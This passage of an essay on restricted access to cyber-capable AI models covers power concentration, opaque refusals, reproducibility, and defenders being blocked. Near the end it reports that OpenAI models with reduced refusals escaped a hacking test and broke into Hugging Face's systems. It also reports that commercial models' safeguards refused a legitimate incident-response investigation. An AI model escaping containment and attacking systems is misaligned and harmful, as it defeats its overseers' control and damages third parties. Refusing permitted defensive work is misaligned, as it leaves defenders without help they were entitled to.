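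Competition has made access somewhat easier. By May, OpenAI and the French company Mistral were offering their own models to organizations without access to Mythos, including European banks, according to Tech Brew. Anthropic has since opened a tier to individuals, and OpenAI's *Daybreak* advertises $1 billion in credits for defenders. Credits help with the price, but a small organization also needs someone who can complete the application and understand the results.

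Shevlane has a more general reply to the complaint that structured access concentrates power. Open release lets everyone use a technology but gives them no say in how others use it. It also doesn't necessarily help the weak. Even when handcuffs are widely available, for instance, the power to arrest people still belongs mainly to the police. Shevlane proposes putting access decisions under governments or independent bodies.

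The reply is reasonable, but it won't answer the complaint until an independent body exists. For now, Anthropic decides most applications alone, and the US government helps review those for the highest tier. A foreign hospital or power company could reasonably object that its access depends on another country's government.

#### Suppression in the name of safety

A developer can use safety as an excuse to keep a commercial advantage, avoid criticism, or exclude people it dislikes. Outsiders have trouble detecting this because a self-serving refusal can look the same as an honest one. The original Glasswing rules raised a similar concern because they restricted warnings as well as the model, although members' own wish for secrecy is a plausible explanation.

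Developers can make abuse easier to detect by publishing their reasons for refusing access. Anthropic lists factors that may lead to a refusal, including an organization's legal environment, the risk that someone could compel it to hand over access, and whether it mainly serves military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. These concerns are understandable but broad enough to justify very different decisions about similar applicants.

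The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020) recommends keeping a record of papers that reviewers reject as too risky, including details such as the authors' institutions, to help reveal discrimination. Access programs could similarly publish how many applicants they refuse, from which countries, and why. It would also help to let refused applicants appeal to someone outside the company that runs the program. Anthropic currently lets them apply again after seven days, but it makes the new decision itself.

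#### Slower reproduction

Other researchers can't repeat an experiment if they can't get the component or the model it used. OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6-Cyber come from an internal test, so a researcher without the test or access to the model can't check them. The same would be true of a paper's results if its agent stayed on a private server. Nobody seems to have measured how much restriction slows research, and the delay probably varies greatly. An approved laboratory may lose a few days, while a student without a qualifying institution may never be able to repeat the work.

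Shevlane suggests letting outside researchers study a hosted system without taking a copy. The developer could run a researcher's analysis program and return the results, or give a trusted researcher deeper access in exchange for confidentiality. This would let people test specific claims, but the developer would still choose who could test them.

Hosting also lets the operator change the system, so a researcher who repeats a test six months later may be testing a different agent. Authors who restrict a component should therefore keep the version they used for their published results and let reviewers run it. This costs little for a harness made of text and code, but much more for a large model.

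#### Defenders locked out

In July 2026, an AI agent broke into part of Hugging Face's systems. The company's security team wanted to use AI to analyze more than 17,000 of the agent's recorded actions. The team first tried leading models through commercial services, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker", according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

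The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own computers. It took hours, instead of the usual days, to work out what the intruder had done and which passwords and keys it had touched. Running the model locally also kept those passwords and the attacker's data inside the company.

Hugging Face didn't yet know who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that the intruder was a group of its own models, which had escaped from a test of their hacking ability, according to SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*. OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' refusals for the test. Restricting customers doesn't contain a developer's own experiments, and in this case the safeguards on commercial models had stopped Hugging Face's investigation.

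Hugging Face advised defenders to choose a model they can run themselves and test it before an incident. It did not conclude that providers should remove their safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many other defenders had similar trouble, with high refusal rates across the leading models.

Vetted access is a partial remedy. Defense Access and Daybreak Blue both now permit incident response and malware analysis, so an approved company should meet fewer refusals. But a company that applies during an attack may wait two days for an answer, and Anthropic warns that its safeguards may still block some permitted work. Under Anthropic's usual data retention, a company would also lose one benefit that Hugging Face got from using a local model, though some organizations are exempt.

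Developers of defensive components can prepare for the same problem. If the university group wrote a skill for investigating break-ins, it could test the skill with an open-weight model as well as a hosted one, and list the hardware the open-weight model needs. An organization whose provider refused to help could then continue the investigation on its own computers.
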